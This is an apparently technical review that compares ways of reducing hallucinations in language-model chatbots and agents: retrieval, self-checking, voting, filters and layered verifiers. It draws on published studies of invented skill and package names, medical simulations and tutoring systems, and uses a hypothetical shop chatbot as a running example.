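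Better searching helped somewhat, and the verifier did best when the software restricted the search to the relevant guideline and section. It then caught 47 of the 59 hallucinations over three runs, compared with 42 for an unrestricted search, and 51% of its flags were correct.

Having GPT-5.4 review a sample of accepted claims using the same passages was useful mainly for deciding which ones a person should check. The doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, but in only 2 of the 89 that it accepted. GPT-5.4 was less help with mistaken refutations, since it repeated 113 of the 235.

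### Deleting, replacing or softening a claim

Deleting a false claim is safer than replacing it, but it can also remove accurate information. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three repairs on 916 answers. One only deleted unsupported claims, another could also substitute text from the source, and the third could also write new text. All three lowered the share of answers that automatic judges labelled as hallucinatory. Deletion alone lowered it the most, and the repair that could write new text lowered it the least.

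In one answer, a claim combined an unsupported date with a correct sentence length. Deleting the claim removed both, while the other repairs kept the sentence length. In another answer, the editor replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about its menu. The replacement was supported but didn't make the original point.

The size of the improvement is hard to estimate because the automatic judges disagreed. Qwen labelled 65% of the rewritten answers hallucinatory, and Gemma labelled 98%. The finding that deletion ranked above free rewriting is more reliable, since it held for every judge.

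Software can also soften a doubtful claim. *Multi-Modal Fact-Verification Framework for Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that replaces simple factual errors, hedges uncertain claims and names the source of disputed ones. The paper reports 67% fewer factual errors, with 94% of the original quality preserved. But a total error count doesn't show whether the system introduced errors into correct claims, so a developer should count corrections and new errors separately. For the shop, a sensible rule would be to replace a refund period only when the current policy states a different one, and otherwise to refer the customer to staff.

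### What verification costs in time and money

Verification needs several extra model calls, and most of the expense comes from processing evidence. In the cardiology experiment, the models processed an average of about 33,000 input tokens and generated about 1,400 output tokens for each corrected answer, although the original answers were six or seven sentences long. One pass cost 1.65 cents, so three passes would cost about 5 cents.

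If 10 of every 100 answers from the shop contained a hallucination and one pass fixed 4 of those 10, each correction would cost about 41 cents at that price. That figure excludes the cost of any sound answers the software made worse.

HalluHard's judge, which reads full documents, took about as long as an OpenAI model with web search and cost about a third as much. Searches for ten answers cost 11 cents, and the rest of the money went to GPT-5-mini.

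The delay from checking may matter more than the cost. Boulanger gives figures for his earlier system MedROAD V2, which combines medical records with an AI assistant. Mandatory web checks of its clinical text reduced hallucinations from about 10% to 3% but made responses three to five times slower. Fabricated citations fell by 85% to 95%, but drug dosing errors by only 50% to 60%.

These are the developer's own figures, and he doesn't say how many answers they are based on. In a related evaluation of the same system, two doctors assessed 50 cases. In a sample of that size, 10% would be five cases and 3% one or two. Boulanger cautions against assuming that MedROAD V3, which has no web check, matches the 3% figure.

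At three to five times the delay, a reply that normally takes two seconds would take six to ten. Checking several claims at once can shorten the wait, but the searches for each claim must run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. The software could also select supporting passages before writing each sentence, so that later checks take less work. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* notes, however, that a valid fact may then be left out because the software missed the passage containing it. The shop could instead verify only claims about money and deadlines, and let the chatbot answer a question about the kettle's colour straight away.

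## Studies that compare the methods on the same task

Separate studies can't show which method works best, because each uses its own questions, models and scoring rules. *HalluScan* tested four small models on three subjects and found that the hallucination rate varied 37-fold between subjects. If a chatbot hallucinates in 2% of its answers on one subject and 74% on another, even a perfect method can lower the first rate by only 2 percentage points, while a mediocre one might lower the second by 20.

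Even relative reductions are hard to compare when the starting hallucination rates differ. A method may halve a rate of 74% just by stopping the model's wildest guesses, whereas the few errors that make up a rate of 2% may be ones that the model repeats every time.

No published study seems to test tone, filtering and grounding on the same questions. Studies of tone compare tones with each other. The warmth study compared warm models with the originals, and Cai and colleagues compared polite questions with rude ones. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) tested four models under five prompting conditions and found that adding constraints consistently worsened the problem of invented citations. It leaves to future work a comparison with retrieval and a test of a filter on the finished text.

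Any ranking of the methods therefore rests on partial comparisons. Most of these studies compare retrieval with self-checking that uses no outside evidence. Several use tasks in which models name things, because software can check whether a name exists.

### Naming skills for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to carry out tasks. It can learn a new task from a skill, a small file of instructions published in an online registry. When developers ask which skill to use, agents often recommend one that doesn't exist. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested defences against this on four open models, using the same 2,000 requests for each.

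The study took its requests from developer forums and the descriptions of published skills. The researchers looked up every recommended name in the registries and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and counted it as invented if they found it in neither. For self-checking, they gave the model its own recommendations and told it to remove any it couldn't verify. For retrieval, software found the ten published skills closest to the request and put their names in the model's input.

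In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of distinct recommended names that were invented. The second is the no-output rate, the share of requests for which the model recommended nothing.

| Model | No added defence | Self-checking | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% / 81.9% | 65.0% / 99.3% | 1.6% / 74.2% | 0.4% / 86.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% / 70.2% | 38.3% / 56.1% | 10.0% / 63.0% | 9.8% / 69.7% |
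| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% / 77.0% | 11.4% / 97.5% | 0.9% / 76.2% | 0.7% / 88.5% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% / 66.5% | 18.0% / 96.7% | 0.6% / 58.4% | 0.1% / 72.5% |
| Average | 40.8% / 73.9% | 33.2% / 87.4% | 3.2% / 68.0% | 2.7% / 79.4% |

The models in the first column already had some protection. In the study's main experiment, they could search the web, and the prompts told them to recommend nothing if they were unsure. Web search helped little because it found pages on related topics without showing whether a skill existed. For example, a search for "text-editor-tool" returns many pages about text editors, even though no skill has that name.

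Self-checking lowered the average rate of invented names by less than 8 percentage points, and three of the four models almost stopped answering. Ministral recommended something for only about 14 of the 2,000 requests, and 65% of the names it gave were still invented. The fourth model, Granite, answered more often after self-checking and invented a smaller share of names.

A separate test by Yuan and colleagues shows why self-checking worked so badly. They asked seven models whether particular skills existed. When the names came from a model's own earlier answers, the model rejected 91% of the invented ones but also 90% of the real ones. Balanced accuracy was 51% on these names and 53% on names from other models, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

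Retrieval cut the average rate from 40.8% to 3.2%, but the researchers had also told the models to recommend only names from the retrieved list. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from the list and how much from the restriction. The shop's equivalent would be to give the chatbot the refund policy and forbid it to state any period not in the policy. Adding self-checking to retrieval lowered the rate by only another half a percentage point, while the no-output rate rose from 68.0% to 79.4%.

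### Whether retrieval only made the models answer less

Yuan and colleagues report that with retrieval, the average no-output rate fell from 73.9% to 68.0%, and it fell for every model. The models recommended skills more often and invented far fewer. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that retrieval makes an agent safer "mainly by answering less", which fits self-checking much better.

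The researchers are right, though, that the models were still of limited use. For requests based on a published skill, the researchers measured recall, which is how often the model gave the correct name.

| Model | Recall without retrieval | Recall with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 2.2% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 20.7% | 16.0% |

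Average recall rose from about 10% to 14%, but the two models that had been best at finding the right skill got worse. One likely reason is that the ten retrieved names often didn't include the right skill, so the restriction stopped the model from recommending it. Even the best model with retrieval gave the right name for only about one request in six.

A low rate of invented names can therefore hide many wrong answers. A skill that exists may still do the wrong job.

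### Requiring models to agree

Yuan and colleagues also tested voting, which accepts a name only if several systems recommend it. They used answers from 12 configurations, each a language model alone or inside an agent program.

| Votes required | Invented names removed | Real names kept |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 92.8% | 44.8% |
| Three | Over 98% | 21.9% |

If 40% of the names in a pool were invented, requiring two votes would lower that share to about 10%, and requiring three would lower it to under 6%. Voting needs no index of real skills, but the developer has to run several models and loses more than half of the real names. The votes were also not fully independent, because five of the 12 configurations used either GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so two votes could come from the same model.

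Voting relies on different systems inventing different names, so it would work less well for the shop's refund period, where several models might all guess 30 days.

### Naming software packages

The skill study follows earlier work on packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download and build on. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known example, by Spracklen and colleagues (2025). Across more than 576,000 code samples, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models didn't exist.

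Spracklen and colleagues also found that retrieval substantially reduced invented packages while largely preserving code quality. Fine-tuning also worked well in early work. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), it lowered the rate of invented packages to 2.66% for some models, but training-based methods require retraining the model and can make it perform worse.

Djire and colleagues ran a broader comparison on eight open models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each model received 1,000 requests in each of four programming languages and had to reply with a list of packages. The table gives the average share of recommended packages that didn't exist, for three of the seven defences.

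| Language | No defence | Self-checking | Greedy decoding | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22% | 19% | 19% | 11% |
| JavaScript | 23% | 18% | 18% | 36% |
| Ruby | 35% | 32% | 30% | 12% |
| Rust | 38% | 33% | 35% | 13% |
| Average | 29.7% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 18.1% |

In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token instead of choosing with some randomness. It takes only one change of settings, but on average it did as well as self-checking, which used up to five rounds of revision. Some of the more complex ways of choosing tokens did worse than no defence, including DoLa, which raised the average hallucination rate to 38.0%.

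Retrieval had the best average, but for JavaScript it raised the hallucination rate by 12.7 percentage points and made seven of the eight models worse. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the index of JavaScript packages or the search settings. The average alone doesn't show this, so the shop should test retrieval separately for questions about refunds, delivery and repairs.

The requests also favoured retrieval, because the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write each one from the description of a popular package, and the search then looked for packages relevant to that request. Real users describe their problems in their own words, which may match the right package less closely.

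### How scoring and the questions change the ranking

A scoring mistake can favour one method over another even when both are tested on the same task. The modules in Python's standard library, such as "math", are built in and don't appear in the public package registry, so earlier studies could count them as invented. Djire and colleagues measured how much this error raised each method's hallucination rate for Python.

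| Method | Correct count | Built-in modules counted as invented |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking | 19.0% | 28.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.3% | 27.4% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 14.3% |

The faulty count reverses the ranking of self-checking and greedy decoding. It also makes retrieval look better than it is, because retrieval led the models to recommend more packages from the registry and fewer built-in modules.

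The researchers also scored usefulness by comparing the recommended packages with real ones suited to the task. A model that recommended nothing scored zero. Greedy decoding had the highest average score, followed by self-checking. Greedy decoding is therefore a reasonable first step for developers who can't set up retrieval, at least with small models like these.

The ranking changed again, and retrieval lost almost all of its clear lead, when the request itself named a package that didn't exist and told the model to use it. With no defence, 73% of the packages in the answers were invented, averaged over all models and languages, compared with 60% with self-checking and 59% with retrieval.

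Different models also benefited from different defences. For Llama-8B, self-checking was best in all four languages. For DeepSeek-6.7B, retrieval was.

### A study in which retrieval barely helped

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) got a different result for Rust, whose packages are called crates. They gave three open models 2,794 programming tasks from Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), GitHub and crate descriptions. The table shows what share of the crates in the models' code didn't exist.

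| Model | No defence | Self-checking | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 21.9% | 18.7% | 20.0% |
| OpenCoder | 19.3% | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.1% | 17.8% | 20.4% |

Self-checking helped all three models a little. Retrieval helped two of them even less and made the third slightly worse. In the study by Djire and colleagues, however, retrieval cut the average hallucination rate for Rust by about 25 percentage points.

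The difference may come from the task. Djire and colleagues asked for a list of packages, while Zheng and colleagues asked for working code and checked every crate the code mentioned. Many errors came from confusing Rust's built-in modules with external crates, which a list of relevant crates doesn't directly prevent. The researchers added a list of ten commonly confused modules to the retrieval prompt, but this evidently wasn't enough.

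The self-checking instructions were also more specific than those in the skill study. The model had to label built-in modules as such and check the exact name of each external crate. If a crate failed the check, the model rewrote the code without it, up to three times. A prompt about one known kind of mistake may work better than a general instruction to remove whatever the model can't verify.

The two studies disagree about how large the benefit is and which method is better, so the shop should test retrieval on complete replies to customers.

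### Checking a simulated patient against a record

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) compares a check based on a prompt with one based on evidence. The system simulates patients to test medical chatbots. Llama-3.1-70B plays a patient who may be forgetful, anxious or vague, and another model plays the doctor. The hallucinations are symptoms or other medical details that the simulated patient invents, not mistakes by the doctor.

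The evidence-based check works as follows.

1. Llama splits the patient's reply into separate medical claims.
2. For each claim, software finds the five closest entries in an index built from the Unified Medical Language System, a US government database that links medical vocabularies. The index marks which entries come from this patient's record.
3. Llama compares the claim with those entries and the record. "I take my blood pressure pill" passes if the record includes a suitable drug, while "I take my diabetes pill" fails if the patient has neither diabetes nor a drug for it.
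4. If a claim fails, Llama writes a new reply, with the relevant part of the record as a guide. After two failed attempts, the software substitutes a reply that contains no medical information.

Claude Opus 4.5 checked the conversations for invented details. Its judgements agreed closely with those of a doctor and a nurse who reviewed 300 of the conversations.

| Control on the simulated patient | Hallucination rate | Realism, from 1 to 5 |
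|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 4.18 |
| Prompt-based check | 17.8% | 4.11 |
| Check against the medical database | 6.7% | 4.05 |

The prompt-based check removed about a quarter of the hallucinations and the evidence-based check removed nearly three-quarters, even though the same model wrote and checked the replies. On 200 claims that the two clinicians had labelled, the evidence-based check caught 71 of the 79 invented claims and wrongly flagged 5 of the 121 sound ones. Llama had a record to consult here, whereas the models in the skill study had to judge names from memory.

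The check adds at least two model calls to each reply, though the database search takes less than 0.05 seconds. The first rewrite fixed only 23% of the flagged claims, and the second fixed another 74%.

Answers were easy to check in this setting because the record defines what is true of the simulated patient. The shop has such a record for a customer's own order, but not for advice on how to remove limescale.

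### Ranges from healthcare research

Reviews cover more methods than any single experiment, but they can't turn separate tests into one. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published between January 2019 and April 2025. They list these reductions in hallucination:

| Method | Reported reduction |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 30–50% |
| Self-reflection (self-checking) | 20–35% |
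| Specialised training | 15–25% |
| Human review | 85–95% |

The ranges for retrieval and self-reflection overlap, and they come from studies with different models, questions and definitions of hallucination. Basu and Huynh therefore didn't pool the results statistically in a meta-analysis. They rated 11 of the studies as high quality, 26 as moderate and 7 as low. Most studies described the benefits in words rather than with standard measurements, and seven of the 44 were themselves reviews.

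The figure for human review is particularly uncertain. The review paper's table lists 85–95% as the reduction in hallucinations, but its text gives the same range as overall accuracy. These are very different results, since raising a chatbot's accuracy from 80% to 90% cuts its errors by half, not by 90%. Human review also takes expert time, and experts can disagree.

Basu and Huynh consider tone only for its effect on users. In one study they describe, people who used a polite chatbot were better at spotting its hallucinations and slower to accept its answers than people who used a neutral one. This caution could reduce the harm when a chatbot states the wrong refund period, but it doesn't make the chatbot less likely to state it.

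### The comparisons side by side

The table also includes results from earlier experiments on tone, honesty instructions and withholding. Methods tested in the same study can be compared, but a larger effect in a different study doesn't mean the method is better.

| Method and study | Compared with | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm training, Ibrahim and colleagues | The same models before training | Error rate up 7.4 points | Fine-tuning, and less accurate answers |
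| Honesty instruction with points, Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini given the question alone | Wrong answers per 100 questions down from 52 to 20 | Right answers down from 45 to 36 |
| Withholding flagged answers, Suresh and colleagues | No filter | Wrong answers per 100 questions down from 58 to 15 | Right answers down from 42 to 33 |
| Self-checking, Yuan and colleagues | No added defence | Invented skill names down from 40.8% to 33.2% | No-output rate up from 73.9% to 87.4% |
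| Retrieval with restricted answers, Yuan and colleagues | No added defence | Invented skill names down from 40.8% to 3.2% | An index to maintain, longer inputs, and lower recall in two of four models |
| Two-vote rule, Yuan and colleagues | Accepting every name | 92.8% of invented names removed | 55.2% of real names lost, and several models to run |
| Self-checking, Djire and colleagues | No defence | Invented packages down from 29.7% to 25.6% | Up to five rounds of revision |
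| Retrieval, Djire and colleagues | No defence | Invented packages down from 29.7% to 18.1% | An index to maintain, and a higher rate for JavaScript |
| Self-checking, Zheng and colleagues | No defence | Invented crates down by 2.2 to 3.3 points | Up to three rewrites |
| Retrieval, Zheng and colleagues | No defence | Between 1.9 points lower and 0.3 points higher | An index to maintain and longer inputs |
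| Prompt-based check, Mansouri and colleagues | No control | Hallucinations down from 24.2% to 17.8% | Slightly less realistic replies |
| Check against a medical database, Mansouri and colleagues | No control | Hallucinations down from 24.2% to 6.7% | Extra model calls and slightly less realistic replies |
| Human review, Basu and Huynh | Varies by study | 85–95%, given both as a reduction and as accuracy | Continuing expert time |

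## What combining defences adds

Developers often run several defences at once, hoping each will catch what the others miss. How much this helps depends on how often the defences miss the same hallucinations, which few studies measure.

### How misses and false alarms combine

Suppose the shop runs two filters on every answer, each of which misses 20% of hallucinations, and withholds any answer that either one flags. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both filters will miss 20% × 20% = 4% of hallucinations.

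Now suppose that neither filter can catch 10% of the hallucinations, perhaps because these come from an outdated page that both filters consult. Each filter also misses one in nine of the rest, so it still misses 20% overall. The share that both miss is:

10% + 90% × (1/9)² ≈ 11%

Nearly three times as many hallucinations now reach customers, although each filter tested alone would score exactly as before. In general:

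joint miss rate = *m* × *c*

Here *m* is the share of hallucinations that one filter misses, and *c* is the share of those that the other filter also misses. *c* is 20% if the filters' errors are independent and 56% with the outdated page. It can't be measured by testing the filters separately.

Withholding an answer when either filter flags it also increases false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, independently of the other, the shop loses 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of them. Withholding an answer only when both filters flag it would cut false alarms to 1%, but would let 36% of hallucinations through. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinations.

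| Rule for withholding | Hallucinations delivered | Sound answers delivered | Delivered rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter only | 20 | 810 | 2.4% | 83% |
| Either filter flags, independent misses | 4 | 729 | 0.5% | 73% |
| Either filter flags, shared misses | 11 | 729 | 1.5% | 74% |
| Both filters flag, independent errors | 36 | 891 | 3.9% | 93% |

A second filter usually blocks more sound answers for each hallucination it stops than the first does. The first filter stops 80 hallucinations and blocks 90 sound answers. If the second tends to miss the same hallucinations as the first, it stops only nine more and blocks another 81 sound answers.

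### How often checks miss the same errors

Real checks miss many of the same hallucinations. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a test of two uncertainty signals on a model that reads images. One signal missed 11.5% of hallucinations and the other missed 9.4%. If the signals were independent, both would miss the same hallucination only about 1% of the time. Flagging an answer when either signal fired still missed 7.6%, with about the same precision as using one signal, because the stronger signal also missed roughly two-thirds of the hallucinations that the weaker one missed.

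Language models that judge text also make similar mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is much the same task as a groundedness check. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

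Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The correlation between judges was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, two judges are worth 1.4 votes and five are worth about two. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

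Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The two judges with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The items were often ambiguous, which could make any group of judges' errors look similar, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Combining hallucination detectors has had similarly weak results. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found that no combination of models beat the best single model on any measure. *PARALLAX* (2026) combined four detectors that all used the same model's hidden states. This lowered the score by 0.062 on RAGTruth and 0.031 on TruthfulQA, but raised it by 0.041 on a third set, where single detectors already reached at least 0.91.

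How the software combines the verdicts also matters. Liu, Xue and colleagues tested current checkers on RAGTruth's answers, which are based on retrieved documents, in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026). Two of these checkers, pplx and jev, are decision models, and gpt-6-sol is a general language model.

| Checker | Hallucinations missed | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
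| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% |

All three have a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%, but they would behave very differently in the shop's chatbot. A majority vote among the three best decision models did worse than the best one alone, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Using a cascade instead raised balanced accuracy by two points, to 84.6%, at a small fraction of gpt-6-sol's cost. In a cascade, the strongest model decides most cases and passes those with the lowest confidence scores to another model. Liu and colleagues chose how many cases to pass on using the same answers they scored, but a fairer test lowered the results by at most about half a point. A cascade still can't correct errors that the strongest model makes with high confidence.

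### The claim that escape rates multiply

In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) of the software company FlowX.AI propose HALO, a system with six layers: answers drawn from approved documents, limits on what the software can do, checks on each answer, abstention when evidence is thin, a log of every step, and monitoring over time. They describe the escape rate, the share of hallucinations that reach users, as "the product of the layers' individual misses".

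If six layers each missed 20% of hallucinations independently, about one in 16,000 would escape. But the log and the monitoring don't stop an answer before the customer reads it, and the other layers may miss the same errors, such as those caused by an outdated refund policy among the approved documents.

Răduță and colleagues refer to independent layers in one comparison, but they didn't measure how often any two layers miss the same hallucination. They tested two parts of the checking layer on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, 35% of which contained a hallucination. One is a matching rule that looks for the answer's details in the source and checks any arithmetic, and the other is a language model that judges the answer.

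| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Matching rule | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.843 |
| Average of the rule and Claude | 0.841 |
| Average of the rule and GPT | 0.837 |

Adding the rule slightly lowered AUROC. Another measure of ranking, average precision, rose by about 0.01, so overall the rule made almost no difference.

The researchers conclude that a simple average is the wrong way to combine the signals. One alternative they suggest, but didn't test, is to abstain if either signal passes its own threshold. At the threshold they chose, the rule on its own caught 84% of the hallucinated answers, but only 41.5% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 64% of the sound answers. Abstaining on either signal would withhold at least that many if the rule kept the same threshold.

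The rule caught 95% of the hallucinated answers written from structured records, such as a table of business details, compared with 48% of the hallucinated summaries. The shop could reasonably use a rule like this for order numbers and refund amounts, but not for general advice.

The paper also describes a hypothetical insurer whose chatbot's hallucination rate falls from 28% to 8%. Nobody has measured the escape rate of the full six-layer system.

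### An honesty instruction and a filter together

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an honesty instruction, a filter and the two together. The instruction told the model to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. The filter, which Hintsanen calls a gate, calculated a support deficit:

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*) / 3

- *A* is the share of three sampled answers that agree.
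- *P* is how much the wording of the answer overlaps with the answer to a rephrased question.
- *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text.

The gate blocked an answer when *S* exceeded 0.55. The combined version abstained if either the model declined or the gate blocked the answer. The test had 50 questions, ten of each kind: answerable, unanswerable, with conflicting sources, with related text that lacked the answer, and unanswerable with pressure to answer confidently. Any answer to a question that called for abstention counted as a hallucination.

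| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that neither method was enough alone. The table doesn't support this for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, where the instruction alone eliminated hallucinations. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate reduced hallucinations from three to two.

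The gate performed worst on conflicting sources. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, it let through hallucinations on 70% of these questions. Suppose the shop's chatbot receives both the 60-day and the 30-day policy. The model picks 60 days and gives the same answer each time, so *A* is high. It gives a similar answer to the rephrased question, so *P* is fairly high. The supplied text contains "60 days", so *C* is above zero. In the answers that Hintsanen examined, the values were at least 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26. Even those minimum values give:

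*S* = 1 − (0.67 + 0.46 + 0.26) / 3 ≈ 0.54

This is just below the threshold, so the gate passes the answer. None of the three measurements tests whether the sources agree with each other. The instruction worked much better because the model has both policies in its input and can detect that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

The test's design favours the instruction. The chatbot was supposed to decline 40 of the 50 questions, so one that declined everything would have scored 80% with no hallucinations. With only ten answerable questions, the test could barely measure how often extra caution makes a chatbot decline questions it should answer. The instruction made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o wrongly decline one of the ten, and the combined version did the same. The gate alone wrongly declined none. Hintsanen wrote the questions for the experiment and tested only one wording of the instruction.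 All three models are old.

A second test gives better evidence for the combination, though only for the weakest model. Hintsanen asked 100 questions with no supporting text and counted any answer as a hallucination. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38 of them with the instruction alone and none with the gate added. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100 with the instruction alone, so the gate could not improve their results.

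The gate's success here follows partly from its formula. Without supporting text, *C* is zero, so the gate blocks even an answer that all three samples agree on unless *P* is at least 0.35. This is close to blocking every answer given without a source. A developer could write that rule directly, without the 22 model calls per question that the combined system needs.

### When a prompt matches the full system

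An improvement credited to a large set of defences can come from a single simple one. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) tested five layers of defence on software that rewrites CVs to suit a job advertisement. The model may add skills the applicant never had, or claim that the applicant used a tool years before its release.

1. The software gives the model the release dates of technologies, so that it can keep newer tools out of older jobs.
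2. A program looks for cloud-computing services that the original CV doesn't mention, and restores the original text if it finds any.
3. A program counts jobs and bullet points to check that none have disappeared.
4. Rules in the prompt forbid the model to invent companies or change qualifications.
5. A separate model reviews the result and can order another attempt.

The researchers ran six combinations on 25 invented CVs, using GPT-4.1-nano at temperature zero.

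| Defences | Detected hallucinations per CV |
|---|---|
| None | 2.48 |
| Prompt rules only | 0.00 |
| Prompt rules and release dates | 0.12 |
| The above and the cloud-service check | 0.08 |
| The above and the count of jobs and bullet points | 0.16 |
| All five layers | 0.12 |

The prompt rules alone had the best score. The full system's score of 0.12 amounts to three detected errors, two of which were probably false alarms over reworded job titles. The extra layers therefore probably did no harm, but the experiment gives no evidence that they helped.

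Indukuri and Agrawal did not test their claim that the success of the prompt rules "does not generalize" to weaker models and higher temperatures. For two other models and three higher temperatures, they ran only the undefended version and the full system, so just one of their 16 conditions used the prompt rules alone. Detected errors in the full system rose from 0.12 to 0.24 per CV as temperature increased from 0 to 1, but that system includes the other layers, so the rise doesn't show how the prompt rules would perform alone.

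The researchers acknowledge another problem with the scoring. The detector that counted unwanted cloud services used the same code as the layer that removed them, so it could find none once that layer had run, even if errors remained. These services accounted for 55 of the 62 errors in the undefended version with GPT-4.1-nano, so the shared code guaranteed part of the full system's large improvement.

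The result for the prompt rules doesn't have this flaw, because the cloud-service layer was switched off and the detector could still find errors. A fairer measure of the full system is the number of technologies placed before their release date. At temperature 0, this number fell from 7 to 1 for GPT-4.1-nano, from 20 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and from 19 to 1 for Llama-3.1-8B. At temperature 1, it fell only from 8 to 4 for GPT-4.1-nano.

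The shop should therefore test its honesty instruction alone before it pays for more defences. It should also score the results using a method other than its own filter, such as having staff read a sample of answers.

### Adding a separate verifier to retrieval

EduGuard, a programming tutor, provides better evidence for combining defences (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). It retrieves course material, chooses a kind of help, and has Llama-3.1-8B write an answer. A much smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then compares each claim with the course material. If more than 20% of the claims lack support, the tutor rewrites the answer once. If the second version also fails, it declines to answer and offers guidance instead.

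The researchers tested the tutor on 600 questions written by instructors and teaching assistants.

| System | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Llama with a tutoring prompt, no retrieval | 16.8% |
| Basic retrieval | 10.8% |
| Retrieval and self-checking | 7.2% |
| EduGuard without its verifier | 10.0% |
| EduGuard with Llama as verifier | 7.7% |
| Full EduGuard | 4.9% |

Removing the verifier doubled the rate of unsupported claims. Having Llama check its own answers gave less than half the verifier's benefit. The verifier is a separate model with different training and a different purpose, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. Self-checking helped more here than in the skill-name study, where adding it to retrieval lowered the rate by only half a percentage point.

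The benefit may be smaller than it looks. Hossain and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of claims without support, which is the quantity the verifier keeps below its threshold. They report agreement between the human raters for correctness and three other qualities, but not for hallucination. If a similar automatic check produced the hallucination scores, it would have favoured the system with the verifier. Human-rated correctness improved less, from 86.8% without the verifier to 90.1% with it.

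The verifier also makes the tutor refuse or rewrite acceptable answers, which the researchers call over-refusal. How often this happens depends on how many unsupported claims the tutor allows.

| Unsupported claims tolerated | Hallucination rate | Over-refusal | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 87.9% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 90.1% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 88.8% |

Moving from the 20% limit to the 10% limit lowers the hallucination rate by about one percentage point but nearly doubles over-refusal.

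The researchers examined 110 errors by hand and found that the most common cause was missing or vague course material, at 31%. Retrieval and verification share this weakness because both search the same collection. If the shop's website has no information on whether a customer needs a receipt, searching it again won't find the answer.

### Layers in a working music service

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Melo*, measured the effect of each added defence in an agent that makes playlists for the Chinese streaming service NetEase Cloud Music. Someone who types "Africa" may want the song by Toto, but a language model may take the word to mean the continent. Melo has three defences against such mistakes. Software looks up each possible name in the music catalogue. The prompt gives rules for weighing the results, for example when a name matches only an obscure artist. Ordinary program code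 checks the model's search plan for known kinds of mistake and forces a revision if it finds any.

| Defences | Requests misidentified | Median time to interpret | Median time to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.0 s | 7.9 s |
| Catalogue lookup | 13.4% | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Lookup and prompt rules | 10.8% | 8.9 s | 9.2 s |
| Lookup, prompt rules and code checks | 9.6% | 9.6 s | 9.7 s |

The first two layers complement each other because the lookup provides evidence and the rules govern how the model uses it. The code checks added only 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance, since results for the full system varied by about two points between runs. The three layers together added about four seconds.

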